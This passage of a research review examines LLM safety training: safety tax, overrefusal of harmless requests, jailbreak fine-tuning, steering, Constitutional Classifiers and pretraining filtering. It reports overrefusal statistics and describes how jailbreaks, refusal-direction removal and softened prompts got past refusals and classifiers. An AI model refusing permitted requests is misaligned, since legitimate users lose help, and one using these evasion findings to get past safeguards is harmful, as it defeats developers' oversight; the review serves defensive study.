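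Later work has mostly tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that got a better trade-off with shorter reasoning, so brevity alone can't explain DirectRefusal's poor result. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples, and reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning across the Qwen3 family. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. It defines the tax as any drop in reasoning performance after safety training, which can be measured but doesn't show whether the model has lost knowledge or just isn't using it.

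### Why training on a model's own answers costs less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a reason why self-generated data might help. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, across dozens of settings. When performance on the new task was equal, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored almost as well as before on older tests, while the supervised models' scores fell much more.

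They attribute this to reinforcement learning being on-policy, which means that the model trains on answers it has just generated. The training makes the good answers more likely, which favours solutions close to what the model already does. Supervised training moves the model towards the dataset's answers, however different they are from its own.

Suppose a model refuses a request 9% of the time in its own words and 1% of the time in the words used by a safety dataset. If training makes it always refuse but keeps the 9-to-1 ratio between the two wordings, its KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.10), or about 2.3. If training makes it always refuse in the dataset's words, the divergence is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. The model always refuses in both cases, but the second divergence is twice as large.

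Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on the new task predicted forgetting on old tasks, regardless of the training method. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, supervised training on the correct answers that were closest to the original model's own caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm, although the researchers did not train any model to refuse requests.

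Thede and colleagues partly replicated this result on legal data. With matched data, supervised instruction training lowered their measures by 12.7% on average, and DPO lowered them by 2.7%. Reinforcement learning, which they tried only on medium-sized models, caused about as little forgetting as DPO on average, though some models became worse at following formats and procedures. DPO caused little forgetting even though it used fixed pairs of answers, so on-policy training isn't the only way to limit forgetting.

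### Hazardous knowledge that remains

Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics while leaving its knowledge of dangerous chemistry almost intact. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama models, the models' biology scores hardly changed. One of the removal methods only deletes the refusal direction from the weights, which can't teach a model biology, so the models must already have had the knowledge behind the dangerous answers they then gave.

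The training objective allows this asymmetry. A refusal earns full reward whether or not the model could have answered, so once the model refuses, there is little pressure to remove the harmful answer from its weights. Meanwhile, useful abilities can drift because the objective doesn't protect them unless the developer adds a remedy such as replaying earlier training data.

The remedies don't distinguish between useful and dangerous abilities either. Replaying general pretraining text, or averaging the weights with an earlier model, helps preserve whatever the model knew, including facts a developer would prefer it to forget. Many of those facts have legitimate uses, so removing them would also make the model worse at legitimate tasks. Filtering the pretraining data instead aims to keep the model from learning such facts.

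It is therefore too strong to say that safety training generally erases pretrained knowledge. Measured ability does drop, sometimes by a lot, but most of the studies that report a drop did not check whether the ability could be recovered. Where researchers have looked for seemingly lost knowledge, they have usually found much of it. Permanent loss is most plausible in small models with little spare capacity and after long fine-tuning, which gives slow changes time to accumulate. To estimate the loss in a particular model, its developer could collect the questions it no longer answers correctly after safety training, exclude those it refuses to answer, briefly retrain it on related material, and ask the questions again. The questions it still got wrong would give an upper limit on what safety training had erased.

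## Why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests

A model can refuse a harmless question even when it is able to answer it. This overrefusal mostly affects requests that resemble harmful ones in wording, topic or form. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that has learned to react to the word "shoot" will refuse both.

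The training data may not show the model which feature matters. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal are

a·h + b·s − 5

where h is 1 if the request is harmful and s is 1 if it contains a suspicious word, and both are otherwise 0. Suppose also that every harmful request in the training data contains such a word and no harmless one does. A model with a = 10 and b = 0 reacts to the harm, while a model with a = 0 and b = 10 reacts to the word. Both refuse 99.3% of the harmful training requests and 0.7% of the harmless ones, so the data can't favour either. But the first model refuses the question about photography 0.7% of the time and the second refuses it 99.3% of the time. Training would have to include harmless requests with suspicious words to separate them.

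### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) argues that models learn to refuse in response to harmless phrases and activities, which it calls "refusal triggers", as well as suspicious words. One example is a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Asking for help and making a video are both harmless, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal.

To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful content from each harmful training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. GPT-4o then reworded each result at three levels, each further from the original. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model that had lost most of its refusals, then counted how many of these harmless requests it refused.

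The model refused 3.6% of the closest rewrites before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. This is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. Better evidence comes from a version also trained on harmless examples, which refused 71.4% of the closest rewrites and 45.4% of the most distant ones. Refusals therefore became less common as the requests became less similar to the harmful training data.

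The activations showed a similar pattern. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on refusals, then gave it ordinary requests from a dialogue dataset called Koala. The model's activations were closer to those for the triggers when it refused a request than when it answered one. This correlation can't show that the similarity caused the refusals.

Xue and colleagues then used the triggers as harmless training examples with helpful answers. The table compares a training set containing 248 of these examples with one containing about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. Both sets also included the same refusals.

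| Harmless data used with the refusals | Koala requests refused | School mathematics refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Attack success on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Triggers | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 2.1% |

The triggers worked much better than Alpaca, but the model still refused far more harmless requests than it had before safety training. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but most of their results contradict this.

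The Alpaca comparison may also exaggerate the benefit. Refusing nearly all school mathematics is an unusually bad result for a model trained on thousands of ordinary instructions. Kim and Kim combined 256 safety examples with only 1,024 from Alpaca, and their Llama-3.1-8B still solved 57% of problems from the same mathematics benchmark.

### Refusal rates of current models

XSTest uses everyday questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam. According to Xue and colleagues, the much larger OR-Bench contains 80,000 automatically generated harmless prompts in ten categories that models often reject, including a hard subset that still challenges strong models. OR-Bench also includes toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

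Current models rarely refuse XSTest prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models agreed, so these rates may miss some partial refusals.

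On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Opus 5 itself refused 6.2%, and a separate classifier run by the provider blocked another 17.4%. The classifier thus accounted for about three quarters of the harmless prompts that got no answer. Anyone who counted only the total would wrongly attribute all of them to the model's training.

Refusal rates on biology requests vary widely. In the baseline condition of *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was given 12 benign research prompts five times each and refused 91.7% of the time. On the full set, which also includes borderline prompts, it refused 97.2% of the time, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1%. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory protocols, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. The two studies used different prompts and different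 models, so they don't show that newer models have solved the problem.

The choice of benchmark also affects which models look most cautious. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a weak negative correlation between XSTest scores and its own measure of overrefusal. The models it tested most often refused harmless prompts about hate and discrimination (16.3%) and sensitive history and politics (13.3%), but refused only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. A low XSTest score doesn't show that a model will answer harmless questions on every sensitive topic.

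### How many refusals are warranted

Because harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, a model that refuses only a small share of harmless requests can still make far more mistaken refusals than warranted ones. Suppose a service receives one million requests, 1,000 of them (0.1%) harmful, and its model refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the rest. The model then refuses 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so under 5% of its refusals are warranted. For at least half to be warranted, it could refuse no more than about 0.1% of harmless requests.

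Now suppose that stricter training raises the refusal rates to 100% for harmful requests and 3% for harmless ones. The model then refuses ten more harmful requests and 9,990 more harmless ones, or 999 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That trade-off may be acceptable for requests about biological weapons, but probably not for requests about petty vandalism.

A benchmark's refusal rate can't replace the 2% in this example, because the benchmark's harmless prompts are chosen to look harmful. If only 1% of the harmless requests looked harmful, and the model refused 20% of those and answered the rest, it would refuse 1,998 harmless requests. About a third of all its refusals would be warranted. To estimate how often its model refuses harmless requests, a developer needs to know what share of its users' harmless requests look harmful.

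### Training on a model's own failures

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* shows how quickly training on jailbreaks can increase overrefusal. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak 64 times. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful, and a prompt's difficulty score was the share of its answers judged harmful. They kept the prompts that worked sometimes but not always, which left 2,388 for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller one.

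They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on the hardest half of its prompts, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers. For comparison, they trained other versions on a random half. They repeated both experiments with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers. The table shows results on WildJailbreak, where "lookalikes" are harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

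| Training | Attack success, 8B | Lookalikes refused, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Lookalikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half with lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half with lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training only on jailbreaks raised refusals from 14–22% to 74–94% across two sets of harmless lookalikes. Training on the hardest half of the jailbreaks also raised refusals of plain harmless prompts, from 4.5% to 32.0% for the larger model and from 5.1% to 55.1% for the smaller one. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts had little effect on refusals of plain prompts and raised refusals of lookalikes by no more than 10 percentage points, so the jailbreak data caused most of the increase. Using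 the model's own answers for training didn't prevent the increase, although Shenfeld and colleagues had found that this kind of training limits forgetting.

Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data recovered part of the loss but raised attack success by 2 to 6 percentage points. Training on the hardest prompts protected better against attacks, while training on the random half led to fewer refusals of lookalikes. The researchers suggest that the easier jailbreaks in the random half may have taught the model finer distinctions.

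A simple statistical model can show whether the training improved those distinctions or just made the language models more cautious. Suppose a language model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses everything above a threshold. The scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. If d is 2, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests also refuses about 24% of harmless ones. Making it more cautious, by lowering the threshold until it refuses 99% of harmful requests, increases its refusals of harmless ones to about 63%. If training instead improves the distinction and raises d to 4, the model can refuse 99% of harmful requests and only about 5% of harmless ones.

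We can estimate d from the table by treating every failed attack as a refusal. Training on the hardest half lowers the larger model's d from about 2.0 to 1.0, and adding lookalikes raises it to 1.7. Training on the random half with lookalikes gives 1.9. The smaller model's d falls from 1.9 to 1.0 after training on the hardest half, and reaches only 1.4 when lookalikes are added to either half. These estimates are rough because some attacks fail without a refusal and real scores may not follow bell curves. But they suggest that none of the training made the models better at telling jailbreaks from harmless lookalikes.

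More attacks succeeded against the mixed versions than against the versions trained only on jailbreaks, so the researchers overstate the result when they call the mixed versions' trade-offs strictly better. On WildGuardMix, another collection of prompts, the random half with lookalikes raised both the larger model's attack success rate, from 3.2% to 4.4%, and its refusals of lookalikes, from 20.2% to 39.8%. The study covered only Llama models, and the researchers decided to report results for half of the prompts after seeing how difficulty was distributed.

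### Giving reasons without a stock refusal

Kim and Kim tested whether overrefusal comes from the answers that models learn to imitate. Most safety examples open with a stock refusal and then explain it. The researchers trained four base models with 7 to 9 billion weights on the same harmful requests, but varied whether the models learned from the whole answer, only the refusal, or only the reasons. Models trained only on the reasons learned to respond to a harmful request by explaining its dangers, without saying that they couldn't help.

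The table shows how many harmless XSTest prompts two of the models answered, and how many harmful requests they answered in two tests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Safety answers used in training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Mistral-7B: harmless | Mistral-7B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% and 2% | 49% | 1% and 0% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 3% and 2% | 56% | 5% and 1% |
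| Reasons only | 71% | 2% and 6% | 75% | 4% and 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 4% and 5% | 83% | 6% and 8% |

Removing the stock refusal made both models answer many more harmless prompts, with a small loss of safety. Average success rates on four jailbreak benchmarks changed by no more than about one percentage point. General ability hardly changed on average, although Llama's MMLU score fell from 52.3 to 46.5.

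By the same rough estimate as before, d for Llama rises from 1.8 to between 2.1 and 2.6, depending on which harmful test we use, so the change seems to have helped Llama distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For Mistral, d rises only from 2.3 to 2.4 on AdvBench, and the share of harmful requests it answers on MaliciousInstruct rises from 0% to 6%. Much of Mistral's improvement may have come from becoming more likely to answer any request, harmful or not.

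Beginning every safety answer with the same words seems to contribute to refusals of harmless requests, even when those words aren't a refusal. When Kim and Kim began every safety answer in the training data with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered 44% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 71% when the answers gave reasons alone. Varying the refusal statement across 15 versions raised the figure from 39% to 55%. A model can easily learn to connect a fixed opening with suspicious words, and a model with shallow safety training depends heavily on the first few tokens of its answer.

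In another test, the researchers added stock refusals only to training answers for requests that contained a particular word, such as "money". The model trained with refusals for "money" answered 36% of harmless prompts containing that word, compared with 60% for the model trained on reasons alone. But models trained with stock refusals for other words answered only 42% of the same prompts, so most of the drop was not specific to the word. The remaining difference is only three of the 50 prompts.

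*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also attributes false refusals to repetitive answers in the safety data. In three safety datasets, distinct pairs of neighbouring words made up 5% to 15% of all such pairs, compared with about 21% in general instruction data. As the share of safety data in training rose from zero to 40%, false refusals rose from 63% to 84%. The 63% rate without any safety data suggests that something else caused most of these refusals, or that the test counted other responses as refusals.

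### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow, rather than choose only between answering and refusing. The model can answer in full, give general information without dangerous details, or decline and suggest an alternative. These options matter most for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

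The training builds on deliberative alignment, but changes the reward in reinforcement learning to

r = h × s

The reward is h × s, where h is the helpfulness of the response and s is its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.1 gets 0.1, while an equally safe general answer with h = 0.6 gets 0.6, so training encourages the model to give useful safe answers instead of bare refusals. But a slightly unsafe answer with s = 0.7 and h = 0.9 gets 0.63, so the formula can also favour a minor safety violation if it makes the answer much more helpful.

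Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the answers. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and openly malicious ones. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%.

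These results are weaker evidence about overrefusal than they first appear, because the largest gain in automated helpfulness scores was on malicious prompts. That gain was more than one point on a four-point scale, but a bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, so the model could gain a point without helping with the request. The gains on benign and dual-use prompts were small. The study also found that the model became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

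Some legitimate users also get less help. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks, but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 left out the technical details even when the wording was neutral, and suggested professional standards and suppliers' documents instead. GPT-5's answer is safer if the user has bad intentions, but o3's full answer would have been more useful to a fireworks technician.

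### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Part of the trade-off would remain even with perfect training data. Suppose 100 people send exactly the same question and one of them plans to misuse the answer. A model that has only the question must either refuse the 99 legitimate users or help the dangerous one. A partial answer can reduce both problems, but it can't remove them if the legitimate users need the same details as the dangerous one.

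Most XSTest prompts do not pose this dilemma. The question about photography is plainly harmless to anyone who understands it, so a model that refuses it has poorly learned the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Current models refuse few XSTest prompts, which shows that developers can largely avoid such mistakes. Kim and Kim's results for Llama suggest that better training answers can reduce overrefusal without an equal loss of safety.

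*SSP-Bench* gives some support to the view that the trade-off is harder to avoid. Across models, it found a correlation of 0.84 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of benign prompts. The correlation can't establish a limit on what training can achieve, because developers who choose different levels of caution would produce the same pattern even if they could all improve both scores with better data.

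Attackers disguise harmful requests as harmless ones, which makes the two harder to separate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fix for the past-tense attack, for example, also made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse more harmless requests. The self-mined study found the same trade-off, even with lookalikes in the training data. Coarse data and stock refusals therefore explain much of why models refuse plainly worded harmless requests, but when harmless requests look like jailbreaks, better data has so far reduced the trade-off but not eliminated it.

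## Whether defences outside fine-tuning avoid the same limits

Developers can also defend a model without fine-tuning it to refuse, by adjusting its activations while it answers, screening its inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, or keeping dangerous material out of its pretraining data. Checking whether the same four objections apply to these methods helps show which problems come from fine-tuning and which affect any defence that learns from examples what is harmful.

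### Steering a model's activations

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it processes a request. The weights stay the same, so a developer can turn the steering up, down or off at any time. *SCANS*, by Cao, Yang and Zhao, computes a vector for each layer by subtracting the average activations for 64 harmless questions from the average for 64 harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction in much the same way.

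When a new request arrives, SCANS replaces the activations a in the middle layers with

a + σ · α · v

Here α sets the strength of the steering and σ sets its direction. If the request's activations resemble a pattern typical of harmful questions, σ is +1, which pushes the model towards refusal. Otherwise σ is −1, which pushes it towards answering.

SCANS cut refusals of harmless XSTest prompts by an average of 24.7 percentage points across four Llama 2 and Vicuna chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat improved most, from 58.0% to 9.2%, but its refusals of harmful XSTest prompts also fell, from 100% to 93.5%, and its MMLU score dropped from 47.2 to 40.5. Llama-2-13B-Chat lost only 0.6 points on MMLU, and the larger Vicuna model also lost less than the smaller one. Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate the method better, but two pairs of older models are weak evidence for a trend.

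SCANS did much worse on newer models when Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) retested it in *Detecting What Queries Seek*. It reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Qwen3-8B answered from 95.2% to 42.0%, and it also made Phi-4-mini and Gemma 3 4B less willing to answer. The method may have misjudged harmless prompts as harmful and pushed the models to refuse them. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, lowering the threshold for that judgment from 0.75 to 0.60 raised refusals of harmless prompts from 9.2% to 65.2%. Luo and colleagues were comparing SCANS with their own method, so they may not have tuned SCANS as carefully as its inventors did.

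Their method, FGAS, steers towards refusal when a request looks harmful and otherwise leaves the model alone. It makes this decision from the output of one MLP layer, which they argue reflects the subject of a request more clearly than the activations that other methods use. FGAS averages this output over the whole request, reduces it to a shorter list of numbers, f, and steers if

cos(f, μ₁) − cos(f, μ₀) ≥ θ

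where cos is the cosine similarity, μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages for known harmful and harmless requests, and θ is a threshold. The table shows the results, with the first two columns averaged over five jailbreak methods.

| Model | Jailbreaks stopped, original | Jailbreaks stopped, FGAS | Harmless XSTest answered, original | Harmless XSTest answered, FGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 66.4% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
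| Gemma 3 4B | 44.0% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 98.0% | 95.2% | 94.0% |

FGAS hardly changed general ability, whereas two other steering methods cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 84.7% to 16.7% and 24.7%. The results for FGAS are impressive for a defence that needs so little compute, but all five attacks predate it, so they show little about how it would hold up against an attacker who knows how it works. Luo and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks to future work.

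### When steering weakens jailbreak resistance

Steering that makes a model more willing to answer can leave it more exposed to jailbreaks, even when ordinary safety tests show almost no change. Goyal and Daumé reported this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (February 2026) for five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They computed the steering vectors from 256 examples, including harmful requests paired with refusals so that the steered models would still refuse genuinely harmful requests. They tested each model on harmless prompts that look harmful, on plain harmful requests, and on 100 harmful requests combined with each of 25 jailbreak prompts.

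The table shows results for partial orthogonalisation, which removes from the steering vector the component it shares with the direction for genuine refusals. Each cell gives the figures before and after steering.

| Model | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
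| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who checked only the first two columns would have seen a large gain in helpfulness with almost no downside.

Ordinary safety tests can miss the damage because they use plain harmful requests, which are easy to recognise. Suppose again that suspicion scores follow bell curves and a model refuses everything above a threshold. Scores for plain harmful requests average three standard deviations above the threshold, and scores for jailbreaks average right at it. If steering raises the threshold by one standard deviation, refusals of plain harmful requests fall only from 99.9% to 97.7%, but refusals of jailbreaks fall from 50% to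 16%.

Goyal and Daumé found that the activations of jailbreaks in Qwen lay close to those of harmless requests, so pushing the model towards answering one kind of request also affects how it responds to the other. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found a similar overlap in fine-tuned models. These findings suggest that the overlap limits any defence that relies on the model's own representation of a request, whether it changes the weights or the activations. The overlap isn't complete, since the layer output that FGAS used still separated most of the jailbreaks in its tests from harmless requests.

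### Constitutional Classifiers

A separate classifier can block a harmful exchange even when the model itself would answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained two, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the model's answer. The training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that separates permitted content, such as school chemistry, from restricted content, such as how to acquire controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category. The researchers translate and reword these examples, disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, and generate new attacks. They then fine-tune language models to label the examples and a pool of harmless text, which helps prevent false alarms.

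The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, because users see the text as the model writes it. Its training minimises

λ · L(text) + Σ L(y, pₜ)

Here y indicates whether the complete answer is harmful, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. The sum penalises wrong estimates at every position. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and it keeps the training stable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

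Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. This matters more than occasional success because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker needs detailed answers to ten questions and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

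That prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which was too much to deploy. The researchers built a more practical version for chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it, using jailbreak techniques missing from its training. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and under 5% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. The improved method refused more, about 1.74% of traffic, when its rules covered the wider set of weapons. Harmless chemistry questions also triggered it more often than other questions did.

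Another test compared the layers directly on a sample of the participants' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training lowered the rate only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Participants had written these prompts to get past the classifiers, often by softening the question, which helps explain why even the model without safety training gave so few harmful answers.

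Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. This result does not show whether a small classifier can protect a much larger model, which Wei and colleagues doubted.

### The 2026 successor

The first classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, so they could miss harm that is clear only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt. To save compute, it then screened exchanges with a less demanding classifier and sent only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

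In the final version, a probe does the first check. It reads activations that the guarded model computes anyway, so it adds almost no cost. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a classifier built from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

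| System | Compute, relative to the earlier design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final version reduces compute about 29-fold relative to the earlier design. The fortyfold saving in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier. The paper also compares the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own copy of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from something other than the new architecture.

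The gain in robustness is less certain. The final version's rate is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. If vulnerabilities occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, which includes the earlier design's rate. The tests also used different guarded models, and the questions and rewards differed between some tests. Still, more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version produced no method that got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four attacks on the earlier design had done so, after an average of 27 hours' work each.

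Expert testers outside the bounty programme have had more success than the bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues report that these testers found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI also attacked various versions, but the paper does not give their results separately.

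Classifiers therefore also struggle to generalise to new attacks, which is unsurprising because developers make them by fine-tuning language models on examples. Their main advantage is that an error in their training can't damage the guarded model's knowledge. A developer can also retrain or replace a classifier when a new attack appears without retesting everything else the guarded model does.

### Filtering the pretraining data

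Refusals, steering and classifiers all leave dangerous knowledge in the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some versions they first removed documents related to biological threats from the data. They used a keyword list to find suspicious documents, and in one filter they then used a small classifier to put harmless ones back. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

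The filtered models did poorly on WMDP's biology questions, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Other safeguards for downloadable models usually fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the filtered models still resisted it after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is only about 0.05% of the amount of text used in pretraining, so an attacker with more data and computing power might get further.

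Filtering could not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breakers helped, but every defence tested failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Filtering also does little against harms that need no specialist knowledge, such as email fraud, because a model that can write good ordinary emails can also write fraudulent ones.

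O'Brien and colleagues used one model size, but Rathi and Radford (2026) tested models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

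This is the clearest case of a defence that improves with scale, but the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford also caution that models that learn efficiently may pick up a subject from the few passages a filter misses. The compute needed for filtering should be easier to manage. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Filtering compute depends on the amount of text, while training compute depends on the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model, so the same filter would take about a tenth of that share for a model ten times larger.

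The objection about lost knowledge applies more directly to filtering than to fine-tuning, because filtering is meant to remove knowledge. Stricter filters also weaken models more in neighbouring subjects. When Rathi and Radford removed more medical text, their models became worse at predicting biology papers, though token filtering caused less of this harm than document filtering.

A model might also need to know about a danger to refuse requests about it. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach to respond properly to toxic requests. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where refusal training generalised better in models trained with token filtering than in unfiltered ones. This may be because toxicity is a style that a model has to recognise, while medicine is a body of facts.

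### How developers combine these defences

Anthropic uses the final version of its classifier system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. It measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a month-long trial on that model's traffic that began in December 2025. Claude Opus 5 also has a separate classifier, which in Jordan's tests blocked more of the hard OR-Bench prompts than the model itself refused. A classifier can therefore refuse very little everyday traffic and still often block harmless requests that look dangerous.

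OpenAI also uses two stages of classifiers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast first stage checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second stage that takes more compute then examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers also apply basic filtering to their training data, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and others.

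Layers of defence help most when they fail on different requests. If trained refusals miss 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 5%, the two together miss 0.5% if their failures are independent, but 5% if every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the model. Real systems probably fall between these extremes, because disguising a request's purpose can get it past both.

The best combination of defences also depends on who runs the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can use all of them. Data filtering is especially valuable for open models, because people who download a model can remove the other defences.

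The table compares fine-tuning with the alternatives.

| Defence | Larger models | New jailbreaks | Lost knowledge or ability | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | Conflicting results on robustness; cost grew more slowly than size in small classifiers | Protection carries over to some attacks but not others | Test scores can fall, but much of the knowledge is often recoverable | Often rises, especially after training on jailbreaks alone |
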